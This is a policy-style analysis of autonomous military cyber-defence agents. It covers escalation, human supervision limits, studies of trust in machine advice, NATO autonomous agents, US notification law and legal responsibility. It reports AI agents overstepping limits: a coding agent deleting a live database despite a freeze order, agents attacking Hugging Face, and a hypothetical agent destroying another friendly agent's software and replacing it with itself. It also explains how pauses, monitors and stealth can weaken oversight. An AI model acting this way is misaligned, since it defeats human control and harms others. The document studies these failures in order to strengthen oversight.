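Suppose B also has an automated defender. It detects the loss of the server and disables a machine in the first defender's country. The first defender classifies this as a new attack and responds again. A lawful countermeasure does not entitle its target to retaliate, so in theory only one side could be in the right. But each system was set up by a government that expects to be the victim, and neither system can determine from network traffic which side broke the law first.

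If each agent used some latitude and made its reply 20 percent larger than the last attack, the tenth reply would be about six times the size of the original attack (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). At the example agent's pace of ten actions a minute, the replies would reach that size after one minute and 38 times the original size after two, long before an officer who needed 20 minutes to investigate could finish. Even if both sides aimed for an exact match, overestimating the damage by 10 percent each time would make the tenth reply 2.6 times the size of the original attack. If they underestimated the damage each time, the replies would shrink.

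The evidence for this danger is mostly theoretical. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, Haataja (2024) warns that wrong legal or factual assessments by automatic defences could escalate a conflict, and Stroppa says the same about software that mistakes a minor operation for an armed attack. There seems to be no public record of two states' automated defences escalating against each other. The systems in DARPA's 2016 contest attacked one another without human help, but the contest required them to, so it is weak evidence of whether defensive systems would start such an exchange.

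The responses that governments have made public were slower and often milder than the attacks. The United States responded to operations it attributed to North Korea and Russia with measures such as sanctions and expelling diplomats, and Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 after an attack on its government's systems. These cases do not prove that people always de-escalate, and governments may also have retaliated secretly. But in each case officials had time to choose a response outside the network, an option unavailable to an agent that can only disable servers.

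If each agent in the example could strike only once before a person had to approve another reply, the exchange would stop at 1.44 times its original size, avoiding most of the growth. The limit would work even if only one side adopted it, provided the other agent replied only to new attacks.

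## Keeping human oversight when operations outrun people

An exchange between two automated defenders can escalate while an officer is still working out what happened. Whether people can control software at that pace depends on how quickly they can stop it and how much it can do before they do.

### Time to stop

The time to stop a system runs from the start of a fault until the system halts. People have to notice the fault, decide what to do and carry out the halt. Suppose the example agent begins to isolate healthy machines, and its operators need 3 minutes to notice, 10 to decide and 2 to halt it. At ten actions a minute, the agent will take this many further actions:

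(3 + 10 + 2) × 10 = 150

If it isolated a different machine each time, the force would lose 3 percent of its logistics network. On average, six of those machines would be among the 200 that handle orders for civilian hospitals.

The defenders can limit what the agent does in those 15 minutes. The table compares three limits, each of which also slows the agent during a real attack. An "outward" action is one that affects somebody outside the network, such as a block at the boundary or a strike on a foreign server.

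| Limit | What a fault can do in 15 minutes | Cost in defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 actions of any kind | None |
| One outward action a minute | 15 outward actions and 135 isolations | At most 60 blocks in place at once |
| Automatic pause after 20 actions | 20 actions | 50 minutes to isolate 100 infected machines, instead of 10 |
| An officer approves foreign targets | No unapproved strikes, but 150 isolations or blocks | One analyst can check three servers an hour |

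The limit on outward actions also limits how many sources of hostile traffic an agent can block. Each block expires after an hour, so an agent that adds one a minute can never block more than 60 sources at once, and an attacker with 120 would always get through. The defenders could set separate limits for blocks and strikes, with a much higher limit for blocks.

The pause does the most to contain a fault. It takes effect after two minutes, before the operators would have noticed anything, and alerts them. The cost in the table assumes that an officer needs ten minutes to review each batch of 20 actions before the agent may continue. An intruder who knew the threshold could set off 20 false alarms and attack during the pause.

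Requiring human approval for action against foreign targets protects the clinic but not the force's own network. The requirement is still worthwhile because the agent can block a server's traffic while an analyst finds out who else uses the server.

The operators could also stop the agent sooner. Most of the delay is in the decision, which might take one minute instead of ten if a duty officer had authority to halt the agent without consulting anyone. The total delay would then fall to 6 minutes, during which the agent would take 60 actions. The officer would sometimes halt a healthy agent, but that mistake is usually easy to reverse. Halting the agent does not restore the isolated machines, so the operators also need a tested way to return them to service.

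Three minutes to notice a fault may be optimistic. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI's technical report indicates that OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Victims may learn of an attack before the operator knows its own system is involved, so a force should give outsiders a way to report damage, though secrecy makes this difficult.

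### What Slammer did in ten minutes

The classic example of software outrunning people is Slammer, a worm that spread across the internet on 25 January 2003. It infected computers running a Microsoft database program and carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. They put the total at 75,000 or more infected computers.

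Many networks began filtering out the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour. This was unusually easy because Slammer used a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that few essential services needed. The filters reduced congestion but came far too late to limit the spread.

The same researchers reported in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, a worm could spread from one machine to all 5,000 on the logistics network in less than two minutes, about a minute before the operators would notice.

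The example agent would not necessarily do much better. It isolates one machine every six seconds, so it could keep up only while one or two machines were infected. To stop such a worm, the defenders would need to block its port throughout the network in a single action, which would be dangerous if the agent did it by mistake. Moore and colleagues point out that if Slammer had used a common service, such as web browsing, filtering that service could have caused more harm than the worm.

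Researchers who studied one fast-spreading worm concluded that defences against such worms must be automatic. Their evidence strongly supports automatic action inside a defender's own network. It gives little support to automatic strikes abroad, because disabling one infected server would have made almost no difference while tens of thousands of others were spreading the worm. Slower human work could also have helped, because administrators could have installed a patch that Microsoft released before the flaw became public.

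Slammer is also an extreme case. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled every 37 minutes. During a 15-minute delay it would have grown by about a third, so people would still have had time to limit the damage. Defenders should decide which threats need an immediate response and let the agent act on its own only against those.

### Why an officer's approval may add little

Even when an officer has time to approve an action, the approval may be a weak check, partly because there are so many decisions to make. Roman (2025), in *Forging the Future*, reports that a prototype of PANOPTIC JUNCTION, an Army monitoring tool, had an 87 percent success rate in detecting malicious activity. The article doesn't give a false alarm rate, which matters just as much to the people who read the alerts.

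Suppose a tool with that detection rate examines a million events a day, of which 100 are hostile, and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand. It would raise 87 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need 18 hours, and only 8 percent of the alerts would be real. Analysts soon learn to expect the next alert to be false.

Officers may also lack the context to judge what they are approving. An Army captain quoted by Garrett says NimbusAI, the tool that finds threats for analysts, "empowers one analyst to act as many". The tool saves a lot of work, but analysts who have not searched the data themselves have less to check its findings against.

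In *Cyber C2*, the Australian defence scientists Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue that commanders struggle to understand and influence cyberspace for three reasons. Cyberspace has too many interacting parts for anyone to comprehend, small changes can transform it, and information moves through it very quickly. More time to decide would help with the speed, but an officer might still not know what depends on a particular machine. The paper leaves remedies to later work.

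Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes both problems worse. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that the operators' established practice of relying on the automated settings also contributed.

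The opposite error, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as a civilian aircraft in 1988, but the crew rejected its output and shot the airliner down. A commander therefore cannot solve the problem by telling officers to distrust the machine.

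### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults respond to advice, with about 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers also told participants that the adviser either had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

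Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI system, the rate varied with their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was about 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to a little knowledge making people overconfident about AI. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds, which suggests that officers may rely more on a machine when they are less able to check it.

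In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are nearly guessing may be sensible to change their answers when a well-tested adviser disagrees. The results are therefore better evidence of who is open to advice than of who trusts a machine too much.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 6.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for the public. (The paper's summary statistics give roughly double both figures, but the ratio is similar.)

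The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5 percent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent for one still in testing, while the public switched 11.7 and 11.4 percent of the time.

To measure automation bias more directly, Kahn and colleagues looked at AI advice in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to identify the aircraft. The public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of these trials. The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to bias and suggest that the cadets' military education and training with AI may be the reason, though they cannot prove it.

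There are other possible explanations for the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 percent of their practice answers right, compared with 52 percent for the public. Skill probably explains only part of the difference, because each extra correct practice answer in the nine-country survey was associated with a fall in switching of less than one percentage point. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the invited cadets chose to take part.

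The advice in the experiment was wrong half the time, and a system in service should be wrong much less often, so the 9 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often an officer would approve a wrong strike. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate. An officer who has seen the agent make 200 good proposals may examine the next one less carefully than a cadet did in a 12-minute survey.

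Training probably wouldn't keep an officer alert for months either. Ghanem cites work by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and is hard to correct through training. This is compatible with the West Point results, because education may help people judge how far to trust an unfamiliar tool without protecting them from the effects of long, uneventful supervision.

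### Choosing how people supervise

There are at least six ways to arrange supervision. The table gives the conditions in which each is likely to work and the signs of failure defenders might notice.

| Arrangement | Works when | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Actions are few and reviewers have their own evidence | Reviews get shorter as the queue grows |
| Veto within a time limit | The limit is longer than a proper review | Vetoes become rarer in busy hours |
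| Advance authority within limits | Mistakes are reversible and the agent cannot change its limits | The agent often reaches its limits, and staff keep widening them |
| Approval by consequence | Staff can tell beforehand which actions could do serious harm | Serious complaints follow "minor" actions |
| Automatic cut-off | Normal activity has a clear upper limit | Staff restart the agent without investigating |
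| Second monitoring system | It makes different mistakes from the agent | It catches planted faults but misses real ones |

**Approval of each action** suits the strike on the foreign server, but the officer's work is hard to assess because the agent rarely makes mistakes. If the agent proposes one strike a day and 2 percent of its proposals are wrong, the officer will see a wrong one about once every 50 days. An officer who never rejects a proposal may be careless or may have had nothing to reject. There is a 36 percent chance that none of 50 proposals is wrong. Carelessness would become the more likely explanation only after about five months without a rejection.

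The defenders could find out sooner by planting false proposals, as Ghanem recommends. With three a month, the officer would see a wrong proposal about every eight days, which would also help keep the officer alert. The agent must not be able to carry out a planted proposal if the officer approves it.

For frequent actions, carefully checking a sample may be better than glancing at everything. The example agent takes 14,400 actions a day and, at the same 2 percent error rate, makes 288 mistakes. One reviewer on duty at all times could spend six seconds on each action. If those checks caught 5 percent of the mistakes, the reviewer would find about 14 a day. If the reviewer instead spent a full minute on each of a random tenth of the actions and caught three-quarters of the mistakes in that sample, they would find about 22 a day.

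Ghanem predicts this result for high volumes but has not tested it. With these invented numbers, more than nine in ten mistakes would still get through, so sampling is mainly useful for showing how often the agent is wrong. The checks also come after the action, so they are unsuitable for anything that cannot be undone.

A veto takes less work than approval because the system goes ahead unless someone objects. But an absent or overloaded officer looks the same in the records as one who agrees. Defenders can reduce this problem by recording whether anyone opened the evidence before the time to object ran out. If nobody did, the action should count as unsupervised.

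**Advance authority** lets people decide before the agent starts, when they have time to think. It depends on limits that the agent cannot ignore. Ghanem recounts a 2025 trial of an AI coding platform in which the agent deleted a live database despite an explicit order to freeze all changes. The operators recovered the data from a backup. The company then separated test data from live data and added a planning-only mode, both of which are more dependable than another instruction.

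**Approval by consequence** reserves human attention for the actions that matter most. The defenders could, for instance, require approval before the agent isolates any of the 200 machines that serve hospitals. If the agent chose machines at random, this would produce about 24 requests an hour, which one reviewer could handle at a minute each. But an intruder who learned the rule could hide on those machines, where the agent would respond more slowly. Someone also has to keep the list of these machines up to date.

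**An automatic cut-off** does not depend on anyone's attention, and it can be a simple counter that does not use AI. It will miss a fault that stays below its threshold. An agent that made one mistake in every 50 actions would not trip the counter, although its mistakes would accumulate over a day. Cut-offs also fail when they trip too often, because staff begin restarting the system out of habit. The time between a pause and a restart helps show whether staff are reviewing the pauses. If a proper review takes ten minutes and the median restart takes 15 seconds, at least half of the pauses are not being properly reviewed.

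A second monitoring system can react as quickly as the agent, which no person can do, but it is less useful if it is another AI model with similar weaknesses. Ghanem describes two 2026 studies of code written by AI models. In one, a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, combining five versions gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors had been fully independent. Both studies were preprints and neither concerned network defence, but they suggest that a second model helps less than its designers might expect.

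Ghanem also cites research by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, who found that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. Replacing both the agent and the monitor with better models could therefore reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to catch. A fixed rule, such as halting the agent if it isolates more than 20 machines in two minutes, would avoid this problem for the faults it covers.

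The example system needs several of these arrangements at once. The agent could isolate and block within set limits, pause after 20 actions, and wait for approval before acting on a hospital machine or a foreign server. The defenders should then run unannounced drills in which they introduce a fault and time the response, because the 15 minutes in the calculation is a guess until they do.

### Practice in the US Army and Cyber Command

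The US Army already runs agents on its networks under human supervision. In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about eight to ten people, to build agents for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. The command now uses 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" to search the Pentagon's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

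Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of the command, spoke about the task force in August 2026, after AI companies had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations. He said his staff discuss every day which risks a person should answer for and which an agent could, but "we have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf."

That statement is about responsibility and doesn't specify how closely anyone supervises a particular action. An officer can be responsible for an agent that takes hundreds of actions without asking. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*, which draws on reporting by Breaking Defense, reports that staff review an agent's output before it moves on to the next task. This puts a person in the loop between tasks, but the control it provides depends on how long the tasks are and what the agent may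 do during them.

Agents must also pass the same kind of job qualification as soldiers before they receive missions. When one makes a mistake, staff show it the right method and it retrains. Retraining that corrects one fault may introduce another, so an agent should have to requalify afterwards. The published accounts do not establish whether the Army requires this.

Eubank said the command had deliberately avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of cost and partly because of concerns about AI governance. This may make supervision easier, since the Army can decide when its models change. US Cyber Command, by contrast, is building infrastructure that lets operators switch between models from any company, possibly including Chinese ones, according to Axios. This avoids dependence on a single supplier, but each new model may make mistakes that operators have not learned to recognise.

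Cyber Command is testing several levels of human oversight, none of which removes people entirely. Novotny, its chief AI officer, argues that existing military rules cover the danger to civilian systems. He said a force that trained a model to attack a whole country would know about the hospitals and schools beforehand and would check that the model did as intended. That may be true of well-known hospitals, but it is less convincing for a clinic that rents space on a shared server, because nobody would find the clinic without looking up that particular machine.

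Pressure to loosen supervision is likely to grow. Under the plan Roman described in 2025, Army Cyber Command expected semi-autonomous agents by 2033, but Eubank said in 2026 that the task force was already "way ahead" of where he had expected it to be. Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the Army's senior staff officer for networks, said the Army defends its network at human speed while its adversaries work at machine speed.

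Someone at the Army's exercise in April 2026 suggested that forces under heavy attack might change how much risk they accept. If so, commanders should decide beforehand which limits they would relax and who could order it, because a tired officer in the middle of an attack is unlikely to judge well whether the agent can safely have more freedom.

### NATO's case for agents that act alone

A NATO research group that worked from 2016 to 2019 argued that people will sometimes be unable to supervise at all. Its report, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), describes a single vehicle, ship or drone whose computers have been infected during a battle. The enemy may be jamming its communications, or it may have to keep radio silence to avoid detection. Any crew on board will probably lack the time and skill to fight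 malware. An agent that waited for instructions would leave the vehicle undefended.

Under the group's proposal, the agent could delete or quarantine software only under rules of engagement, and only on the computer where it was installed. It could copy itself to other machines in exceptional circumstances, but never outside friendly networks. A human controller could observe, redirect or update it whenever communications allowed.

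Kott and colleagues accept that the agent might disable friendly software or destroy important data. They argue that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. This argument is strong for a vehicle under fire but much weaker for an office network, where a mistaken deletion could do more harm than a short wait for an analyst.

The group made a similar distinction in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018). They would leave less important connected systems to conventional security centres, and use autonomous agents for weapons, communications and command systems in combat. The less important systems include office and information systems, whose listed uses include logistics. Even researchers who strongly favour autonomy would therefore normally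 keep the example agent's network under human supervision.

An appendix to the longer report describes 28 seconds in the life of such an agent. The timings are invented, but they show how little a request for human help may mean:

- At 0.2 seconds, the agent detects suspicious activity on its device, and almost immediately contacts its command centre.
- At 3 seconds, with no reply, it asks two other friendly agents for advice.
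- At 12 seconds, still without an answer, it blocks or redirects the malware's communications.
- At 23 seconds, one of the other agents replies, but its digital signature is invalid.
- At 28 seconds, the first agent quarantines or destroys the other agent's software, then replaces it with a copy of itself.

The agent waits less than three seconds for its command centre to reply. A person could not read the agent's message in that time, so any useful reply would have to come from another machine. A wait this short could be reasonable against fast malware, but it should not count as human supervision.

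The last step is more troubling because the agent acts against software on another friendly device, even though the main report allows destructive actions only on the agent's own computer. An invalid signature might mean that the enemy controls the other agent, but it might also result from a damaged or forged message. An enemy who could forge such messages might trick friendly agents into attacking one another. It would be safer for the first agent to ignore the reply and leave the other device alone until someone could examine it.

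Stealth also makes supervision harder. The group wants its agents to hide from enemy malware, which may mean sending few messages and disguising those. This protects the agent but gives its operators less information about what it is doing. The group partly addresses the problem by requiring the agent to report, on request, data that help a controller judge whether it is still trustworthy. A controller who cannot reach the agent cannot get these data, which is a good reason to give the agent less authority when it is out of contact.

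### When the example agent loses contact

The NATO group's argument applies to the example agent if an attack cuts its link to its operators. If the agent then stopped completely, an intruder could defeat it just by breaking the link. But a faulty agent that carried on as before could isolate the whole network, and nobody could tell it to stop.

The defenders could choose a middle option, in which an agent without a link could isolate up to 20 machines and block traffic for an hour at a time, but could not disable a foreign server. If the agent was at fault, the force would lose at most 0.4 percent of its machines. If the attack was real, the agent could contain a small infection while technicians restored contact, though a larger one would spread.

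The technicians also need a way to switch the agent off without the link, such as a physical control at the site. The defenders can test the arrangement by cutting the link during a drill. They should check that the agent can no longer strike, and measure how long someone takes to reach the switch.

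## Scrutiny and accountability when operations are secret

If the example agent disables a foreign server by mistake, somebody has to find out what happened and who should answer for it. Journalists, aid workers and survivors often do part of this work after an air strike, but people outside the armed forces may not know that a cyber operation took place.

### What secrecy removes

Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, points out that a cyber operation has no war zone where reporters can talk to troops. The victims may also know little. Staff at the clinic would see only that their booking system had stopped, and might blame the hosting company. Stuxnet showed the plant's operators false sensor readings, so the equipment seemed to be working normally. Victims who don't know they were attacked have no reason to complain of an attack.

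Secrecy also reduces the number of officials who can object. Deeks describes a dispute among US agencies that took weeks to resolve, over whether to warn countries hosting computer services used by the Islamic State group before sabotaging those services. The first Trump administration later gave military commanders more authority over offensive operations and other agencies less say. This probably made decisions faster, but a diplomat who could predict how another state would react might no longer hear about the plan.

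Legal advice may also become more limited. Bobenrieth and Watts (2024), in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, expect wartime cyber decisions to move from large headquarters to small, scattered units whose lawyers are generalists. They describe a 2017 exercise in which the only lawyer advising a corps-level operations centre for three weeks was less than a year out of law school.

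### Stealth and supervision

Every report that an agent sends home is traffic an enemy might notice. Suppose each message has a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the agent. If it reports every hour for 30 days, it sends 720 messages and the chance of exposure is about 51 percent. If it reports once a day, the chance falls to 3 percent, but its commander may not hear of a mistake for 24 hours.

A detailed log on an enemy machine may reveal the agent, and an agent that erases itself, as the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE, may destroy the only record of what it did. Records made before launch avoid both problems, because a force that accepts a silent agent can still keep the orders, the exact code and the test results at home.

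### Whether autonomy weakens legislatures

Deeks argues that legislatures already struggle to follow cyber operations and that autonomy will make this harder. Legislators may not know that a system exists, because budget laws don't have to describe each weapon. They may also have trouble learning the rules for using it. Congress spent months trying to see the classified policy on approving offensive cyber operations.

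Even overseers who have access may not understand the technology. In 2013 the US director of national intelligence disclosed that the National Security Agency had unintentionally misdescribed its phone-records programme to the court supervising it, partly because the agency's staff lacked a shared understanding of how the system worked. Legislators generally have less expertise and sometimes very little money. Hungary's defence committee had a budget of €4,000 in 2004.

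Autonomy also leaves no time to consult a legislature about a particular reply that software launches within seconds. Most laws that require advance approval for military action make an exception for sudden attacks. The US executive branch claims that it needs prior approval only for operations large enough to count as war under the Constitution. On that view, a cyber operation would almost never need it.

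Deeks also answers much of her own argument. People have to set an autonomous system's limits before they use it, so a legislature can set some of them. It could name the permitted adversaries and effects, or require that effects be reversible and that the software stop before an exchange escalates. Congress passed a law of roughly this kind in 2018, allowing the president and defence secretary to authorise action against continuing campaigns of cyber attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The law would cover an autonomous system's response only if the system could identify which state was attacking, and Deeks warns that another state might disguise its attack as one from the four.

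She adds that transparent algorithms might be easier to audit than human decision-makers. Investigators can rerun a fixed program on the same data, whereas an officer's memory fades. This advantage is smaller with a language model, because its output may differ each time and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the action. Machine records are therefore better for checking whether an agent stayed within its limits than for explaining why it chose a target. Checking limits is still valuable, because a legislator who doesn't understand the model can ask whether the agent ever disabled more than one server per approval.

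Deeks suggests giving the job of checking to a commission of independent experts with security clearances, which would report to the legislature and publish an unclassified version of its reports. She cites Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the use of surveillance powers, as one precedent.

### What the Pentagon must report to Congress

Under section 395 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". An operation is sensitive if it meets all three of these conditions:

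- The armed forces carry it out.
- They intend a cyber effect against a foreign terrorist organisation, or against a country with which the United States is not in hostilities or has not publicly acknowledged them.
- Officials determine that it has a medium or high level of collateral effects, intelligence gain or loss, likely political retaliation or unintended detection, or the secretary decides that it warrants notice.

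The duty to notify covers both defensive and offensive operations. It does not apply to covert action, which the government reports separately to the intelligence committees, or to training exercises if every country where the effects will occur consents. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations* still included the 48-hour deadline as of Public Law 119-102.

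A better-hidden operation is less likely to meet the condition about detection. An agent that rarely reports home could therefore leave Congress as well as its commander less informed, unless the operation is sensitive for another reason.

Section 396 covers cyber capabilities that the military has approved as weapons. The secretary must report each use within 48 hours and send a summary of the legal reviews every quarter. The exceptions for covert action and exercises apply here too, but the duty continues during open hostilities. Another section of the U.S. Code requires quarterly briefings on military cyber operations, including clandestine ones.

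The French government must notify the National Assembly within three days of a military intervention abroad. The Assembly may debate the intervention but votes only if it lasts more than four months. In Germany, the armed forces need parliament's approval before a non-defensive deployment abroad, except in imminent danger. Unlike the American notification law, these rules can give legislators a vote. But they were written for troop deployments, and it is unclear whether they cover an operation that sends nobody abroad.

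### When the 48 hours begin

Section 395 counts 48 hours "following such operation" but does not define whether an operation is a whole mission or a single action. Suppose US Cyber Command activates an agent on day 1 of a 30-day mission. The agent disables a server on day 10, and its report arrives on day 13. By then the 48 hours have passed if the operation is the single action, but they have not started if it is the whole mission.

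| Event that starts the clock | Notice due | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Day 3 | Nobody knows the target yet |
| The agent's action | Day 12 | The deadline passes before the commander hears of the action |
| Arrival of the report | Day 15 | Less frequent reports would delay the notice |
| End of the mission | Day 32 | Congress hears 22 days after the server went down |

The wording does not mention discovery, so it best fits the agent's action or the end of the mission. Section 396 counts from the "use" of a weapon, which more naturally means each strike. The secretary could settle this in the procedures that both sections require, and must tell the committees about any change to those procedures at least 14 days before adopting it. A sensible procedure would require a notice at activation stating the agent's limits, then another for each effect outside the force's own network.

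Section 395 may not cover accidents, because it applies only if the forces intended a cyber effect. If an agent sent to map a foreign network broke it by mistake, there might be no duty to notify, even if the damage was serious.

The law also fits the example agent's strike poorly. If the defender were the United States, openly at war with state A, section 395 might not cover a strike on A's forces through a server in B. Section 396 would cover it if the military had approved the agent as a weapon. Even notice given within the 48-hour deadline could come too late. The agent takes 28,800 actions in 48 hours, and Deeks warns that two states with autonomous systems could escalate significantly in that time.

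### When a commander is criminally responsible

A commander who launches software intending or knowing that it will kill civilians can be directly guilty of a war crime. Liability is harder to establish when the commander intended nothing unlawful but failed to control the software. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, apply the doctrine of command responsibility to such cases, which holds commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or repress their subordinates' crimes.

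The doctrine of command responsibility developed for soldiers, but Buchan and Tsagourias argue that an autonomous cyber weapon can also be a subordinate, because it operates within a system of command even when it makes its own choices. The commander must have "effective control" over the weapon, meaning the practical ability to prevent or repress its crimes. An officer who can watch it, change its orders and switch it off clearly has this control. Control is doubtful if the weapon is inside a closed network, as Stuxnet was, and absent if it pursues a goal entirely outside its commander's framework.

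The commander must also have known, or had reason to know, about the crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers a commander who "should have known", which Buchan and Tsagourias read as a duty to seek information. Earlier tribunals required that some warning already be available to the commander. Suppose the example agent mistook civilian servers for military ones in an exercise. A commander who read the exercise report and fielded the agent unchanged would meet the knowledge requirement under either standard. One who never asked for a report might meet it only under the Court's stricter standard.

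Nobody expects a commander to predict everything a learning system might do. However, Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon without control over it, reliable predictions of its behaviour, or tests of it in the environment where it will be used. This standard matters for stealthy agents because, without it, a commander could avoid liability by choosing an agent that rarely reported.

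Before launch, commanders' duty to prevent crimes includes ensuring the weapon has been tested, limiting where and for how long it can act, and learning its weaknesses. They need not inspect every line of code. If they learn during the operation that the weapon is about to commit a crime, they must correct it or shut it down where they can. If it is out of reach in an enemy network, Buchan and Tsagourias think commanders may have to warn the enemy. Afterwards, commanders must have the fault repaired or withdraw the weapon. An officer who takes over a faulty weapon should do the same, although tribunals have generally refused to hold new commanders liable for crimes committed before they took charge.

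The argument is a useful guide to what careful commanders should do, but a less secure basis for conviction. Buchan and Tsagourias cite no court that has treated software as a subordinate. They also have to explain how software can commit a crime, since most war crimes require intent or knowledge. They suggest that software can have a kind of awareness, but prefer to argue that the wrongful act is enough. They compare such an act to a killing by a mentally impaired soldier, for which a commander can still be liable.

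That answer relies heavily on the wrongful act. The legal difference between hitting a civilian object by honest mistake and targeting it deliberately lies in someone's state of mind. If the software has none, a court could mistake an accident for a crime. The requirement that the commander be at fault would reduce this danger but not remove it.

### When the state is responsible

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do with software, whether or not any individual is guilty. If everyone involved acted reasonably and the agent still disabled the server in B unlawfully, prosecutors would have no case, but the defender could owe B reparation.

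Buchan and Tsagourias note that "effective control" means control over subordinates when applied to a commander, but control over a particular wrongful act in the law of state responsibility. The second meaning usually matters when a state has acted through private individuals. A state cannot avoid responsibility for its own forces by showing that the commander had lost contact with the agent.

State responsibility therefore covers some of the harm that criminal law misses, but it does little for victims of an operation that stays secret. B has to know whose software disabled the server before it can make a claim, and any payment would go to B rather than directly to the clinic.

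### Private companies in American operations

Responsibility is harder to trace when a company conducts the operation. The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) set up the American programme for vetted companies to act against foreign criminal groups. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, oversee the programme. They must review every "cyber operations package" and approve it in writing before a company acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force.

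A company that finds it has gone beyond its approval must stop and notify the programme immediately. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company would forfeit if it broke its contract.

These controls are fairly strict on paper, but the memorandum does not define how much one package may contain. If a company used an AI agent, one signature might cover a single server or a month of unsupervised actions. A classified annex or the programme's operating procedures, which the memorandum required within 60 days, could set a limit.

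Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the memorandum does not exclude AI agents. It calls for realistic testing, live monitoring, a way to shut agents down and tamper-proof logs. It also calls for senior officials to certify each AI system and inform several congressional committees of their decisions.

The memorandum requires an annual status report to two White House officials and does not mention Congress. Section 395 does not fill this gap, because it covers only the armed forces and this is a law enforcement programme. Other reporting laws may apply, particularly to intelligence work.

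*The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more favourable. CSIS argues that companies could add speed and scale, and notes that the government has long bought offensive cyber services from contractors. It still asks which legal authority the companies would use and which committees would oversee them. Companies fear prosecution under the American law against unauthorised computer access, so CSIS recommends blanket legal protection at first, with a review after a year. Protection would encourage firms to join, but if it also blocked lawsuits, outsiders would lose one of the few ways to learn what happened. CSIS also suggests a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, which seems a safer place to start.

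The memorandum forbids action only against groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and a group counts as neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. CSIS reads the prohibition more broadly, as covering groups associated with a state. Under the memorandum's text, a gang that takes some orders from a foreign intelligence service could be a lawful target of the programme. This default avoids months of investigation, but it also makes it easier to strike a foreign state's partner while treating the matter as ordinary crime.

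The United States is responsible for what a company does on its instructions, but its responsibility is less clear if the company's agent exceeds them. A state is responsible for what its own soldiers do even when they disobey orders, whereas its responsibility for what a private company does may depend on how closely it controlled the operation. The memorandum calls for "complete oversight and control", so the government would find it awkward to deny responsibility later.

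### The record a reviewer needs

Whoever conducts the operation, a reviewer can reach a finding only if the right evidence survives. For the example agent, the record would need at least these parts:

| Record | What it can establish | What remains unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and legal advice | Who authorised the agent, and for what | Whether the strike was part of the mission |
| Limits in force | The caps, target lists and expiry times at that moment | Whether the agent broke a limit or nobody had set one |
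| Model version and settings | Whether this was the version that reviewers cleared | Whether testers are examining the right software |
| Permissions | Which machines the agent could reach | Whether withholding access would have prevented the harm |
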